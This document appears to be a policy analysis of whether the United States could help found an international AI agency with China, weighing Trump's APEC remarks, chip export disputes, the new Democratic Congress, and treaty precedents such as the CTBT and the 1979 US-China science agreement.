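In a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and said the United States would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, by China's account, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence when he met Xi that day.

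These positions are consistent if his objection is to rules made by a large international body. Neither a direct line between two capitals nor a group led by the United States would subject Washington to other countries' votes. Four days before the speech, his government had signed a declaration with nine Pax Silica partners on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The partners may want more than that. Britain, Australia and Japan have all worked on model testing, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the same summit that it was "past time" for international frameworks on AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

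The administration's record with existing organizations is consistent with this reading. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. Officials said they would rather spend money in standard-setting agencies where the United States competes with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union. An AI agency that China had joined might therefore appeal to Washington as a place to compete. Competition is a weak basis for restraint, but it may be enough for work on standards.

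The administration and Congress have also been divided over chip sales to China. The administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though none had shipped. Trump allows these sales and refuses global rules, while the next Congress seems to want roughly the opposite.

### The new Congress

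On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The House will have at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans. Trump keeps his veto and has promised to become "Mr. Veto", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A treaty would need the same number of Republican senators.

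Democrats are more supportive of AI rules than the administration. In September, 17 senators asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on developing and testing frontier models, with technical verification (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). But their party also wants tighter chip controls. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker in January, strongly supports the chip restrictions in the Senate's defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A Democratic Congress may therefore ask for an agreement with China while ruling out looser chip controls, the concession most likely to secure one.

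Semafor found in May that the argument over AI talks with China didn't divide neatly along party lines. That month Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Opinion has probably moved since then, because the senators' letter and the Liccardo–Kiley bill came four months later, after the Hugging Face attack. But 17 senators are still 50 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty.

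Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict that American courts would make American companies obey an AI agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. If they are right, ratification would bind only the United States, which gives sceptical senators a serious argument against it. The obvious answer is better verification. Beijing could also reply that American compliance, however well courts enforce it, may end when the next president takes office.

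Public opinion gives a president some room to cooperate with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2025 that 53 percent of Americans favored friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 percent a year earlier, though a Pew survey the same year found that 77 percent had an unfavorable view of the country. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. None of these polls covered Chinese inspectors in an American data center, and winning public support for them would be much harder than for a hotline.

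### A rejected treaty and a renewed agreement

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 to 51 on ratification, 19 votes short of the 67 needed. Opponents argued that monitors might miss small explosions and that the United States might someday need tests to keep its warheads reliable. Yet for decades afterward the United States kept the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992. An AI treaty would face similar objections, because inspectors can miss a small training run and companies will say they need to keep experimenting.

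By contrast, the US-China science agreement that Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979 was renewed about every five years without a vote in Congress. Some Republicans wanted to let it die, and it lapsed in August 2024. That December the two governments extended it for five years, but they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Cooperation survived hostile politics because the executive could renew the agreement alone and because the two governments dropped the subject an AI agency would cover.

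### Which option needs least from Congress

A bilateral core needs the least at the start, because the president can run an incident line and exchange testing practices under his own authority, with existing staff and money. The main legal danger is a clause like the Wolf Amendment, which would restrict this option more than any other. A practical difficulty is that, according to Asia Society, neither government has an institution that combines technical testing with authority over national security. A president can reorganize offices without a treaty, but he would probably want money for it.

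Parallel blocs would require almost as little of the United States at first, because it would only continue working with its partners. For the American bloc to become a regime, the United States would need a federal law on frontier AI. If the blocs later merged, every objection to China would come up again in Congress.

Once an agency has inspectors, the allies-first option becomes the easiest to pass. Congress would still have to write the inspectors' rights of entry into law, but senators would be voting on visits by British and Japanese engineers. If China were a founder, the same bill would also admit Chinese engineers, and opponents could defeat a treaty with 34 Senate votes. A bilateral agreement with inspections would be at least as hard to pass, because half the inspectors might be Chinese. O'Keefe's allied framework also leaves the chip bills mostly intact until China qualifies to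 join, when Congress would have to decide whether to lift their restrictions.

A president could co-found an agency with China fairly quickly if it only assessed models, wrote voluntary standards and passed on warnings. He would need the support of Congress if the agency were to enter American data centers or stop American training runs, and members of Congress have lately agreed on little about China other than restricting it.

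The United States is now less certain than China to help found an agency of the first kind. China has signed most recent texts on AI and ratified the WAICO agreement within four months, while the United States withdrew from international organizations during 2026. Neither country is currently likely to help found an agency that conducts inspections. The American obstacles are easier to foresee, since Congress publishes its bills and vote counts, and the 2028 election will replace the president who made the speech in Shenzhen. China would have to decide whether to open its own data centers to inspection in return for his successor's signature.
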